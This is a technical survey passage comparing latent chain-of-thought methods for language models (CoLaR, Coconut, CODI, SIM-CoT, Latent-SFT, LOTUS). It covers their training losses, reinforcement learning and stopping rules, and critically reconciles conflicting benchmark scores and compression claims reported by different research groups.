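The choice of latent loss affects accuracy most, followed by the scaling, while randomness contributes almost nothing here. Tan and colleagues call the reasoning tokens in the language loss crucial, but removing them lowers average accuracy by only 0.6 points at c = 2 and 1.6 at c = 5. On GSM-Hard at c = 5, removing them raises accuracy from 5.9% to 6.5%.

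Training on random compression factors helps. For every test factor except 5, the model trained on all five factors did better than a model trained only on that factor. Another model, trained on factors 1, 3, 5 and 7, also worked at 2, 4 and 6, with somewhat lower accuracy. CoLaR doesn't work well with fractional factors such as 1.5 or with factors above the largest it was trained on.

Because a latent token approximates a sum of embeddings, comparing it with the embedding table can reveal which tokens it contains. If c embeddings are perpendicular and equally long, each has a cosine similarity of 1/√c with their scaled sum. That gives 0.71 for c = 2 and 0.45 for c = 5, far above the 0.02 typical of random directions. On the spoons problem at c = 2, CoLaR produced seven latent tokens and stopped. The embeddings nearest to them contain both equations, 21/7=3 and 5*3=15. At c = 5, the nearest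 embeddings leave out less informative tokens such as the brackets. The match is much clearer than in Latent-SFT's solution to the egg problem, but this is one example, and the reader has to supply the order of the tokens within each group.

### How the scores hold up elsewhere

Other groups have reproduced CoLaR's scores on the bare equations. Yerram and colleagues obtained 41.2% on GSM8K at c = 2, 32.7% at c = 3 and 29.6% at c = 4. But their baseline with written reasoning reached 61.9% on the same Llama model, so compressing by a factor of 2 lowered accuracy by about 21 points rather than 9.

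CoLaR's advantage over Coconut is less certain. Tan and colleagues report that CoLaR averaged 41.7% at c = 5 and Coconut 27.6%, with Coconut scoring 23.1% on GSM8K. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Latent Path Exploration via Potential-Guided Subtrajectory Balance*, tested publicly released Llama versions of both methods. Coconut scored 33.2% on GSM8K and CoLaR 25.5%, with about six latent steps each. On four other sets of arithmetic problems, they averaged nearly the same, 48.9% and 48.8%. With GPT-2, CoLaR scored 7.6% on GSM8K and Coconut 30.1%.

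CoLaR's results conflict when the reasoning chains are written in ordinary sentences. Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K solutions that averaged 78 tokens. CoLaR scored 17.2% at c = 2, while a model that answered directly scored 21.2% and one that wrote out its reasoning scored 53.5%. In a separate experiment with chains of about 93 tokens, Tan and colleagues report 40.4% for CoLaR and 47.5% for written reasoning. They followed another paper's protocol in that experiment, so the training data may account for part of the difference between the two sets of results.

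CoLaR's training may also damage abilities unrelated to arithmetic. Xie and colleagues ran the official GSM8K checkpoint on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It scored 25.4%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while the original Llama model scored 46.1%. They attribute the drop to compression at every step, which they say rewrites the mapping from hidden states to tokens. However, they did not test a model fine-tuned on the same bare equations without compression, and such a model might also have lost much of its general knowledge.

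### Reinforcement learning

The supervised stage trains CoLaR to imitate written chains. Reinforcement learning instead rewards any chain that leads to the correct answer. Tan and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same question:

1. The model produces a group of G attempts, each consisting of a latent chain and an answer. In their experiments, G is 8.
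2. Each attempt gets a reward r of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The software converts the rewards into advantages, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).
4. An update makes the attempts with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no signal.

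Coconut always produces the same thoughts for a given question, so its attempts could differ only in the answer text and wouldn't be useful for this comparison. CoLaR's latent head produces different vectors each time, and some may lead to a correct answer when the average vector doesn't.

GRPO also needs to calculate how probable each attempt was. For attempt oᵢ at question q, its loss uses the ratio

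ρᵢ = π_new(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q)

where π_old is the model that produced the attempt and π_new the model under training. The objective to maximise is the group average of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 0.8, 1.2)Aᵢ). Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio further once it has moved 20% in the desired direction. For a latent token, both probabilities are densities that follow from the Gaussian formula. A raw hidden state has no such density. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) deals with this by calculating the ratio only where the model writes text.

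### Averaging the advantage over the chain

CoLaR divides each attempt's advantage evenly among its latent steps and answer tokens, so shorter correct attempts get stronger reinforcement per position. Suppose that in the group above, one correct attempt has 10 positions and another has 50. Each position receives 1.73/10, or 0.173, in the short attempt and only 0.035 in the long one. Wrong attempts of the same lengths receive −0.058 and −0.012 per position, so the penalty per position is also larger for the shorter attempt.

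Tan and colleagues expect this to encourage longer reasoning while the model is still looking for correct solutions, and shorter reasoning once it has found them. On MATH, validation accuracy rose from 9% to 14% while chains grew from 40 to 60 latent steps. Chains then shrank to about 20 steps while accuracy stayed between 14% and 16%. After that the model began to overfit, and training stopped at about 4,000 training steps.

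*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats the same division by length as an unintended bias in GRPO. In models that write their reasoning, it favours short correct answers but also penalises long wrong answers less than short ones. The paper also identifies a bias in the division by the standard deviation, which gives different questions different weights. For example, if only one of eight attempts is correct, that attempt has an advantage of 2.65, but if two are correct, each has an advantage of 1.73.

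### Harder problems

For MATH, Tan and colleagues used c = 2 and the likelihood loss, and allowed at most 128 latent steps. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of reasoning tokens or latent steps in brackets. The first model is related to the DeepSeek model in Latent-SFT's tests but smaller.

| Version | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
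| Written steps | 23.5 (209) | 9.7 (210) |
| CoLaR, deterministic head | 9.0 (99) | 3.1 (134) |
| CoLaR, likelihood loss | 8.9 (57) | 5.3 (83) |
| With reinforcement learning | 14.3 (10) | 7.1 (16) |
| With reinforcement learning, no averaging | 13.8 (128) | 0.0 (128) |

Reinforcement learning raises the 1.5B model from 8.9% to 14.3%, still more than 9 points below written reasoning. The written-reasoning baseline is probably low, since 209 tokens of reasoning is short for a model of this family. Without averaging, the 1.5B model gains almost as much accuracy but always uses the maximum number of steps, while the Llama model collapses.

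After reinforcement learning, the 1.5B model takes about 10 latent steps on problems whose written solutions average 209 tokens, or one step for roughly 21 tokens, although the nominal compression factor is still 2. The reward depends only on the answer, so a latent token need not remain a sum of two embeddings. The model may encode more information in each vector, or it may increasingly answer from the question alone. A direct-answer baseline trained with the same rewards would help separate these possibilities, but Tan and colleagues do not include one.

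They also tested an 8B Llama model at c = 2. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

| Version, 8B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 76.5 (94) | 54.6 (168) | 35.7 (216) |
| CoLaR | 70.8 (47) | 45.8 (68) | 32.4 (101) |
| CoLaR with reinforcement learning | 71.9 (13) | 52.4 (18) | 37.5 (67) |

On MATH-500, reinforcement learning recovers most of the accuracy lost to compression, with about a tenth as many steps as the written chain has tokens. On GPQA, CoLaR scores 37.5%, against 35.7% for the written-reasoning model it learned from. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so the lead is fewer than ten questions. Only CoLaR had reinforcement learning, and before that stage it was 3.3 points behind. Reinforcement learning also improved written reasoning in the later *Latent-GRPO* experiments, so a fair comparison would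 apply it to both models.

On easy arithmetic, the gain is mainly shorter chains. The 8B model improves by only 1.1 points on GSM8K, but its chains become less than a third as long. In their conference slides, Tan and colleagues list the lack of a significant accuracy gain on simple problems as a limitation. Xie and colleagues also found almost no gain using the official code and the 1B model, whose GSM8K score moved from 23.31% to 23.35%. However, they started from a lower score than Tan and colleagues, who had obtained 32.3% with the same loss.

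### Making the randomness useful

Random latent tokens make exploration possible, but most random changes to a vector don't correspond to another way of solving the problem. Zeng and Zhang's method, SUBLAT, therefore scores intermediate states as well as final answers. Like CoLaR, it samples each latent state from a Gaussian, but it compares how probable the correct answer is given that state with how probable it is given a state from a different question. CoLaR gives every step in a chain the same share of the advantage, whether or not that step helped. With Llama, SUBLAT scored 34.1% on GSM8K, and CoLaR scored 25.5% at c = 5. SUBLAT also learns from a model that is given the written chain, so the better scoring of states may not account for the whole gain.

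The amount of noise may also need to vary between steps. *DLaR* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model should explore more where it is uncertain. By that argument, CoLaR's soft-MSE loss is a poor basis for exploration, because the spread that minimizes it is the same at every step, while the likelihood loss lets the spread vary. DLaR uses mixtures of token embeddings with Gumbel noise, as the revised Latent-SFT does, and raises the temperature τ when the model's prediction is more spread out. But τ divides both the noise and the log-probabilities, so raising it doesn't simply add noise; it makes the mixture more even without changing which token has the most weight.

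## CODI, SIM-CoT and how the methods compare

CODI and SIM-CoT keep Coconut's loop, feeding the last hidden state back as the next input, but give the model more guidance about what its latent steps should achieve. CODI compares the model's internal state just before the answer with the state it reaches after reading written steps. SIM-CoT adds a second network that must recover each written step from a latent vector. Both appear to bring Llama's performance much closer to that of written reasoning than Coconut does, but published scores for the same method on the same test differ by up to 42 points.

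### CODI

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train a single model on two tasks at once. As teacher, the model reads the question and learns to write the steps and the answer. As student, it reads the question, takes six latent steps and writes only the answer. There is no curriculum, so the student takes all six steps from the start of training. The loss has three parts:

L = α · L_teacher + β · L_student + γ · L_KD

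With question x, written steps s, thoughts z₁ to z₆ and answer y, the first two parts are ordinary next-token losses, averaged over the tokens:

L_teacher = −log p(s, y | x)

L_student = −log p(y | x, z₁, …, z₆)

The third part is a form of knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another:

L_KD = (1/M) Σₗ |sg[h_teacher,ₗ] − h_student,ₗ|

Here M is the number of layers, and the vectors are the outputs of layer l at the colon in "The answer is:". The operator sg (stop gradient) treats the teacher's vector as a constant, so the loss pulls the student towards the teacher and not the reverse. Vector lengths vary a lot between layers, so Shen and colleagues divide each layer's vectors by the standard deviation of the teacher's.

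CODI uses the colon because everything the model has worked out must be available there. The paper also derives that a written chain approximately adds a term to the state at the colon, which the student can learn to reproduce. The derivation leaves out the attention softmax, so it motivates the loss but doesn't prove that the loss works.

The teacher's chains leave out the last written step. In the spoons problem, the chain includes 21/7=3 but not 5\*3=15, so the teacher's state at the colon has to include the result of the multiplication. If the chain were complete, the teacher could copy the 15, and the student would be imitating a state produced by copying. The table gives GPT-2's percentage accuracy on GSM8K for altered versions of CODI.

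| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CODI | 43.7 |
| Separate teacher, trained alongside a student that also learns to write steps | 42.7 |
| No learned mapping between latent steps | 42.5 |
| Separate teacher, trained beforehand, with a student that also learns to write steps | 42.2 |
| Last written step kept | 31.7 |
| Separate teacher, trained beforehand, with a student that doesn't learn to write steps | 27.1 |
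| No L_KD | 24.5 |
| Direct answer | 19.1 |

The student needs to learn written reasoning as well as match the teacher's state. Using one model for both tasks adds only a point compared with training a separate teacher alongside the student.

CODI passes each hidden state through a two-layer network and a normalisation before feeding it back. Without this learned mapping, it feeds back raw hidden states, as Coconut does, and its accuracy on GPT-2 falls by 1.2 points to 42.5%, still about 8 points above Coconut's original result. This suggests that on GPT-2, Coconut's training limits its accuracy more than the embedding mismatch does. Shen and colleagues did not repeat the test on Llama, where the mismatch might matter more.

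CODI nearly matched the 44.1% that GPT-2 scored with written steps. Llama-3.2-1B scored 55.6% with CODI and 61.6% with written steps. CODI took 0.27 seconds per problem, compared with 0.73 for written steps.

CODI gives the early thoughts little direct guidance, because the error signal reaches the first thought only after passing back through at least six steps. Shen and colleagues expect this to become a bigger problem for longer chains. The colon is also an imperfect choice, because when an answer begins with a minus sign, the state at the colon predicts only the sign, and the number comes from the next position. Removing problems with negative answers improved the results.

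### SIM-CoT

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, give every latent step its own target. They designed the method after finding that Coconut's training could collapse as they added latent steps. During training, a decoder with the same architecture as the main model receives a latent vector zₖ and has to write out the corresponding step sₖ. If yₖ,ₜ is the t-th token of that step, the loss is

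L_step = −Σₖ Σₜ log p_dec(yₖ,ₜ | zₖ, yₖ,₁, …, yₖ,ₜ₋₁)

and the total is λ_step · L_step + λ_ans · L_ans, where L_ans is the main model's loss on the final answer. The gradient of L_step passes through the decoder into the latent vectors and then into the main model. The decoder plays no part when the model answers a question, so SIM-CoT needs no more computation than the method it extends, which can be Coconut or CODI.

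In the spoons problem, the decoder must produce 21/7=3 from the first latent vector and 5\*3=15 from the second. The decoder isn't given the question, so the first vector has to convey the 21, the 7 and the division. The vector doesn't have to contain the 3, because in training the decoder receives the correct earlier tokens of the step and can do the division itself once it has "21/7=". A low L_step therefore shows that a latent vector identifies the step, but not that it contains the result.

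With GPT-2, SIM-CoT raised Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K from 36.6% to 44.8% and CODI's from 42.0% to 42.6%. With Llama-3.2-1B, it raised Coconut's from 33.2% to 42.2% and CODI's from 52.7% to 56.1%. Written reasoning scored 42.7% with GPT-2 and 58.4% with Llama-3.2-1B.

For the 1B Llama model with CODI, larger decoders lowered the score from 52.7% with no decoder to 50.4% with a 3-billion-parameter decoder and 50.0% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Wei and colleagues suggest that a decoder of the same size works best because it starts from the same model and shares its internal representations.

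### How directly the latents are supervised

The methods differ in what training compares with a target, and where.

| Method | Target | Position of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | remaining written steps and answer; finally only the answer | after the latent steps |
| SoftCoT | written steps and answer | after the soft tokens |
| CODI | answer and the teacher's hidden states | after the latent steps |
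| SIM-CoT | the matching written step, through a decoder | every latent step |
| Latent-SFT | token probabilities from an encoder | every latent step |
| CoLaR | a sum of token embeddings, and one of the tokens | every latent step |

Wei and colleagues call Coconut's supervision answer-level, CODI's trajectory-level and their own step-level. The first label fits only the end of Coconut's training, since earlier stages also train on written steps. The second overstates CODI's supervision, because CODI matches the teacher at a single position after the whole trajectory. Cui and colleagues instead call Coconut and CODI weakly supervised, and SIM-CoT and CoLaR strongly supervised. In their noise tests, the strongly supervised methods generally depended more on their latent steps.

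A method with stronger supervision can still be less accurate. CoLaR has a target at every latent step, but in Cui and colleagues' comparison with Llama it scores 25.2%, while Coconut scores 37.0%. The two methods also differ in how they build their latent tokens and how much they compress, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of supervision.

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) provides a better test by changing the supervision within a single architecture. Its method, LOTUS, places six blocks of 25 latent positions after the question, one block for each expected step. The model processes all 150 positions in parallel for six rounds. In each round, every position receives its own hidden state from the previous round, added to a learned embedding. After the last round, the ordinary output head has to predict one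 token of the written step at each position.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. All versions also train on the answer.

| Supervision of the latent positions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3 |
| CODI's match with a teacher | 64.4 |
| Written steps, through a SIM-CoT-style decoder | 69.9 |
| Written steps, through the model's own output head | 70.0 |

Using written steps as training targets adds almost 7 points, and at this size it makes no difference whether they reach the latents through a decoder or the output head. On GPT-2, however, the decoder version averaged 35.5% and varied widely between runs, while the output-head version scored 44.1%. During training, the decoder is also given the correct earlier tokens of each step. With those tokens, it ranked the correct next token first 84.3% of the time, compared with 64.5% when it had to rely on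 its own output.

CODI's loss adds 1.1 points in this architecture, although removing it from CODI itself lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 19 points. How much it helps evidently depends on the model and on how the latent steps work. LOTUS also scores 63.3% with no supervision of its latents, slightly above the 62.3% that SIM-CoT reaches on the same model. Extra parallel positions can therefore raise accuracy as much as a target at each step does.

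### Why the published tables disagree

The table collects GSM8K scores, in percent, for Llama-3.2-1B trained on the same set of equations. Each column comes from a different group.

| Method | Shen and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Wei and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 61.6 | 49.4 | 58.4 | 61.7 |
| Direct answer | 30.9 | – | 28.8 | – |
| Coconut | – | 23.1 | 33.2 | 37.0 |
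| CODI | 55.6 | 13.3 | 52.7 | 55.6 |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | – | – | 56.1 | 56.0 |
| CoLaR, factor 5 | – | 26.8 | – | 25.2 |

A method scores about the same whenever the test uses its developers' own version. Cui and colleagues ran the released checkpoints of CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR where these existed, and got scores within 2 points of the originals. Large differences appear where one group had to rebuild another's method. No Coconut score in the table comes from Coconut's developers.

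The 13.3% for CODI almost certainly reflects a failed reproduction. A Llama model that answers directly scores about 30%, and the much smaller GPT-2 scored 24.5% even without CODI's distillation loss. Tan and colleagues worked from the published description because neither CODI's code nor its model was available at the time.

They also trained every method with a learning rate of 0.0001, an eighth of the rate that Shen and colleagues used for CODI on this model. Lack of computing time is a less likely cause, because they allowed up to 96 GPU-hours (12 hours on eight A100s), while Shen and colleagues needed about 48.

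The low score for written reasoning may come partly from how Tan and colleagues sampled tokens. They used a temperature of 1 and drew from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the distribution. Shen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which almost always picks the most probable token. Random sampling harms written reasoning more than Coconut or CODI, because an error can enter at any token in a written chain, while Coconut and CODI sample tokens only for the answer. If each of 25 tokens had a 1% chance of an error that made the answer wrong, 22% of otherwise correct chains would fail, and a score of 61.7% would drop to 48%. This explanation is untested, since no run in these comparisons changes the temperature alone.

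### Which claims of superiority survive

CODI still outperforms standard Coconut, by 19 points with Llama in both Cui and colleagues' and Wei and colleagues' comparisons, and by 9 and 5 points respectively with GPT-2. A better curriculum closes some of the gap. Cui and colleagues mixed earlier stages into Coconut's later training, giving stage i a share proportional to i + 1. This raised Coconut's score from 34.1% to 41.1% with GPT-2 and from 37.0% to 39.7% with Llama. Aswal and colleagues' mixture brought Llama to 51.7%, but the latent thoughts contributed little to that result.

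CODI's near-tie with written reasoning on GPT-2 is also consistent across three comparisons, with a difference of less than a percentage point in each. CODI scored 43.7% against 44.1% for written reasoning in Shen and colleagues' results and 42.0% against 42.7% in Wei and colleagues', and both methods scored 43.6% in Cui and colleagues'.

SIM-CoT's advantage over CODI on these two models doesn't hold up. Its 3.4-point gain with Llama-3.2-1B depends on a CODI baseline of 52.7%, which is 2.9 points below CODI's original score. The released checkpoints differ by half a point. Cui and colleagues found SIM-CoT 1.4 points behind CODI on GPT-2. The gain over Coconut is better supported, because SIM-CoT still leads by 5 points with Llama when compared with Cui and colleagues' higher Coconut score of 37.0%.

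Wei and colleagues also claim that SIM-CoT on Coconut beats written reasoning with GPT-2, by 44.8% to 42.7%. The lead is only 0.7 points over Shen and colleagues' written baseline of 44.1%, which is within the test's margin of error.

Tan and colleagues claim that CoLaR beats existing latent methods by 14.1 points at similar compression, averaged over the four arithmetic sets. That lead depends on the low scores they report for Coconut. Wei and colleagues report an average of 36.8% for Coconut, which would cut the lead to about 5 points, though their Coconut took more latent steps. Against those scores, CoLaR would still do better on SVAMP and MultiArith but worse on GSM8K. Shen and colleagues' scores for CODI average 56.4% with six latent steps, while CoLaR averages 48.8% with ten steps even at compression factor 2.

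The problem also affects Latent-SFT, because Deng, Pang and colleagues list the same scores for Coconut and CODI as Tan and colleagues. Their revised version averages 55.8% over the four sets with about ten latent steps. CODI's original scores are slightly higher and were reached with fewer steps. Latent-SFT is still well ahead of CoLaR, but it doesn't set the new record among latent methods that its developers claim.

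### What counts as a shorter chain

Deng, Pang and colleagues say that Latent-SFT at a compression factor of 2 makes reasoning about 5.5 times shorter. Replacing two tokens with one vector should only about halve its length. The difference comes from the length reported for the written chains. Tan and colleagues and the first version of the Latent-SFT paper both report an average of 25.6 tokens on GSM8K for a written baseline that scores 49.4%. The revised version reports the same accuracy but an average of 70.1 tokens.

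Averaged over the four arithmetic sets, the written chains have 21.4 tokens by the first count and 56.5 by the second, while Latent-SFT takes 10.3 steps. The shortening is therefore

56.5 / 10.3 = 5.5

by the longer count, but

21.4 / 10.3 = 2.1

by the shorter one. The shorter count fits the method. On GSM8K, Latent-SFT takes 12.8 steps, and at two tokens per step these cover 25.6 tokens, exactly the length of the shorter chains. In the egg problem, Deng, Pang and colleagues themselves describe the latent chain as nearly 50% shorter than the written solution, which is also a factor of about 2.

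The longer count may refer to solutions in full sentences. Shen and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B wrote 25.4 tokens on average when trained on bare equations and 68.8 when trained on sentences. If the longer count does refer to full sentences, most of the claimed shortening comes from dropping them, which doesn't require latent reasoning. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the model trained on equations was also faster than the one trained on sentences (0.73 seconds per problem compared with 1.62) and more accurate (61.6% compared with 54.1%).

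Other speed claims depend on the baseline in the same way. CODI is 2.7 times as fast as reasoning written in equations and 5.9 times as fast as reasoning written in sentences. On the 3B model, LOTUS's reasoning phase is 2.5 and 6.9 times as fast, respectively. Both papers report both figures, so readers can tell how much of the speedup comes from the style of the written solution.

### The gap by dataset

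The next table shows how many percentage points each method gains or loses compared with written reasoning. All scores on the four arithmetic sets are for Llama-3.2-1B. The first figure in each pair uses the written baseline from the same paper as the method's score, and the second uses Shen and colleagues' baselines of 61.6%, 15.6%, 66.7% and 99.3%. The Coconut scores come from Wei and colleagues.

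| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | MultiArith | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | −25.2 / −28.4 | −6.9 / −8.6 | −22.0 / −23.0 | −33.4 / −36.0 | – |
| Coconut with SIM-CoT | −16.2 / −19.4 | −4.6 / −6.3 | −21.8 / −22.8 | −9.0 / −11.6 | – |
| CODI | −6.0 / −6.0 | −2.8 / −2.8 | −5.6 / −5.6 | −3.2 / −3.2 | – |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | −2.3 / −5.5 | −1.2 / −2.9 | −4.2 / −5.2 | −0.5 / −3.1 | – |
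| CoLaR, factor 2 | −9.3 / −21.5 | −2.8 / −6.5 | −4.9 / −11.8 | −1.9 / −8.0 | −4.4 / −8.8 |
| Latent-SFT, factor 2 | +3.0 / −9.2 | +0.5 / −3.0 | +0.8 / −5.4 | +3.6 / −2.5 | +6.0 / −12.8 |

Against a common baseline, CODI scores almost the same with and without SIM-CoT on all four datasets, and Latent-SFT no longer beats written reasoning on any of them. This second set of figures may understate the performance of CoLaR and Latent-SFT, because their developers sampled at higher temperatures than Shen and colleagues did. However, Yerram and colleagues found a 21-point gap for CoLaR on GSM8K, which is consistent with the second set.

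CODI does worst relative to written reasoning on GSM-Hard, where it keeps 82% of the written model's accuracy, compared with 90% on GSM8K, 92% on SVAMP and 97% on MultiArith. CoLaR and SIM-CoT on CODI also keep the smallest share on GSM-Hard and the largest on MultiArith. The losses in percentage points look small on GSM-Hard only because written reasoning also does badly on it. The lower shares suggest that latent steps handle GSM-Hard's large numbers less reliably than written steps do.

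The pairs in the MATH column mean something different. For CoLaR with the 1B Llama model, before reinforcement learning, the first figure is for the full MATH test and the second is for MATH-500. The set-ups also differ, and the written baseline scores 9.7% in one and 28.6% in the other. For Latent-SFT, both figures are for a 7B model on MATH-500. The first compares Latent-SFT with written solutions cut off at about 4,000 tokens, and the second compares it with full-length solutions.

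### Larger models

The table shows GSM8K accuracy, in percent, by model size. The LOTUS scores come from Fan and colleagues and the rest from Wei and colleagues.

| Model | Written steps | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.1B) | 42.7 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.4 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71.5 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.7 | 61.1 | 64.1 | – |

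SIM-CoT's gap to written reasoning grows from 0.1 points on GPT-2 to 2.3 at 1B and 9.2 at 3B. Fan and colleagues conclude that latent methods fall further behind as models grow. But part of the increase at 3B could come from using fewer latent steps. Wei and colleagues' token counts imply about 12 steps for the 1B model and six for the 3B and 8B models.

LOTUS cuts the gap at 3B to 1.5 points, and to 0.9 with CODI's loss added. Fan and colleagues reuse Wei and colleagues' scores for the baselines at this size, so the table isn't an independent check on CODI or SIM-CoT. Over several runs of a separate test with written sentences, LOTUS averaged 68.1% and written reasoning averaged 68.4%.

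LOTUS achieves this by doing more computation in parallel, not by compressing the chain. It uses 150 latent positions, compared with about 28 tokens in a typical written solution, and processes all 150 in every round. Fan and colleagues measured the speed gain on a GPU handling one question at a time, when much of its capacity would otherwise be idle. On a busy server, the extra computation could cancel the gain.

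The same caution about the baseline applies to Latent-SFT's 3B result. Deng, Pang and colleagues report 62.4% for Latent-SFT and 61.1% for written steps, but Wei and colleagues' written baseline for the same model is 10 points higher. Latent-SFT, CODI and SIM-CoT all score between 60% and 63% at this size.

At 8B, SIM-CoT scores higher than written reasoning on SVAMP (79.4% vs. 73.1%) and MultiArith (100% vs. 98.3%). CODI alone also beats written reasoning on both. SVAMP problems need at most two operations, so there is little reasoning to compress. On GSM8K, where chains are longer, SIM-CoT is 7.6 points behind written reasoning.

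The 8B model can do better with written steps than that comparison suggests. It scores 71.7% when trained on bare equations, hardly more than the 3B model. Without further training, the instruction-tuned 8B model scored 79.6% in Xu and colleagues' tests, more than 15 points above SIM-CoT.

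## How many latent steps: fixed and variable budgets

The latent budget is the number of latent steps a model takes before it must answer. Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT use the same budget for every question, usually six steps, regardless of how long the written solution is. If a written chain has N tokens and the budget is B, the compression factor is N/B, so when chains vary in length, a method can't keep both the budget and the factor constant. CoLaR and Latent-SFT fix the factor instead of the budget.

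The number of latent steps is also different from the number of layers. Each latent step goes through every layer, so with six latent steps GPT-2 runs its 12 layers seven times, or 84 layers in sequence, to produce the first token of the answer.

### Six steps for every problem

Coconut uses six latent thoughts on GSM8K because its curriculum has three stages that add two thoughts each. A final stage then removes any written steps that remain in longer solutions, without adding more thoughts. Hao and colleagues print a four-step problem about the yearly price of having grass cut, which loses one written step in this final stage. An eight-step problem loses five at once, after 15 epochs in which the model always wrote them out.

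The table compares two problems under Coconut's budget and under CoLaR with a compression factor of 2. It assumes that every written step takes seven tokens, as in the spoons problem.

| | Two written steps (14 tokens) | Eight written steps (56 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut: latent steps | 6 | 6 |
| Coconut: latent steps per written step | 3 | 0.75 |
| Coconut: tokens per latent step | 2.3 | 9.3 |
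| CoLaR: latent steps | 7 | 28 |
| CoLaR: latent steps per written step | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Coconut gives each step of the short problem four times as much computation as each step of the long one. CoLaR's budget grows with the length of the reasoning text. At this compression factor, Tan and colleagues measured an average of 6.1 latent steps on SVAMP, 7.4 on MultiArith, 12.7 on GSM8K and 14.0 on GSM-Hard. But the extra steps on GSM-Hard come from longer numbers, not more operations, so text length is only a rough guide to how much reasoning a problem needs.

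The two logic tasks don't have this problem, because none of their chains has more steps than Coconut has thoughts.

### Deciding when to stop

With a constant budget, the software inserts the end marker after the sixth thought and the model has nothing to decide. Hao and colleagues don't describe how they trained the stopping classifier that they tried as an alternative, but *Schema-Anchored Latent Reasoning for Semantic Parsing-Based Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2026), which turns questions into formal database queries, gives a simple version. A linear layer r converts each hidden state into a probability of continuing and a probability of stopping. If the annotated solution has T steps, the correct label is "continue" for h₁ to h_T and "stop" for the next hidden state, and the loss is the average cross-entropy:

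L_term = (1/(T+1)) Σₜ CE(r(hₜ), yₜ)

A classifier trained on these labels learns to predict how long the annotated solution would be. Its loss doesn't depend on whether the model could already answer correctly.

*SLPO* (2026) uses the answers themselves. It samples latent chains up to a maximum length, halts each one at every candidate length and has the model answer from there. If s(hₜ) is the stopping head's output at step t, the probability of stopping exactly there is

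P(τ = t) = s(hₜ) · Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ₜ₎ (1 − s(hⱼ))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability that the stopping head assigns to chain lengths that lead to the right answer. If three, four and six steps all do, the loss is equally low whichever of them the head chooses. A second stage uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, adjusting both the stopping decisions and the latent steps. In *Learning When to Stop*, Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025) also train a stopping head by reinforcement learning, and penalize chains that are long relative to the other attempts at the same question.

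CoLaR stops latent reasoning when its language head predicts the marker that ends a written chain of thought, so it needs no separate head for stopping. A learned switch extends this idea by letting the model enter and leave latent mode at any point in a written solution.

Hao and colleagues found that letting a classifier decide when to stop worked about as well as a constant budget, but they give no scores, and their tasks were unlikely to show a difference. On ProsQA and ProntoQA, GPT-2 does about as well under the same curriculum without feeding back any hidden states. GSM8K is a better test, but the curriculum never gives a problem more than six thoughts, so a classifier could learn to stop earlier than the constant budget but never later. That might save time on short problems, but it couldn't show whether an eight-step problem would benefit from 16 thoughts.

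### Stopping earlier than in training

Coconut's curriculum suggests varying the budget by taking fewer latent thoughts, say two instead of six, and writing out the remaining steps. When Cui and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 on GSM8K, the model often skipped the remaining steps and went straight to the answer. They attribute this to the later training stages, in which the answer always directly follows the end marker, so the model loses its earlier ability to continue reasoning in words after the marker.

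They repaired the collapse by mixing earlier stages into later ones, the change that raised Coconut's GSM8K score with GPT-2 from 34.1% to 41.1%. Stage 3, for example, draws 10% of its examples from stage 0, 20% from stage 1, 30% from stage 2 and 40% from stage 3 itself. The model then wrote out the missing steps when it had fewer thoughts. When the training solutions were in sentences, mixing raised the score with the full latent budget from 24.9% to 33.5%. (One of their tables lists 34.09% for the repaired GPT-2, which is the old model's score and probably a copying error.)

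The size of the gain depends on details that nobody has isolated. Mixing in other stages lowered GPT-2's score by about 5 points in Aswal and colleagues' runs, but Hao and colleagues report similar performance with and without it.

Cui and colleagues used the repaired model to vary how many reasoning steps were latent before the rest were written as text. They fixed the first few steps as latent steps, sampled 100 written continuations and took the most common answer. Accuracy was 44.2% after one latent step and fell steadily to 39.4% after five. In a control that wrote the same opening steps as text, accuracy stayed between 42.7% and 44.1%. For this model, each replacement of a written step with a latent one reduced accuracy, though the first had almost no effect.

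### When extra steps do harm

Coconut's training often fails to make use of a larger budget of latent steps. Hao and colleagues saw the loss spike with three thoughts per written step, and Wei and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply and then fluctuated after they added a fifth latent token. In the failed runs, the latent vectors became nearly identical, and decoding them gave much the same numbers at every position, with little trace of separate steps. SIM-CoT's decoder works against the vectors becoming alike, since two identical vectors can't yield two different written steps.

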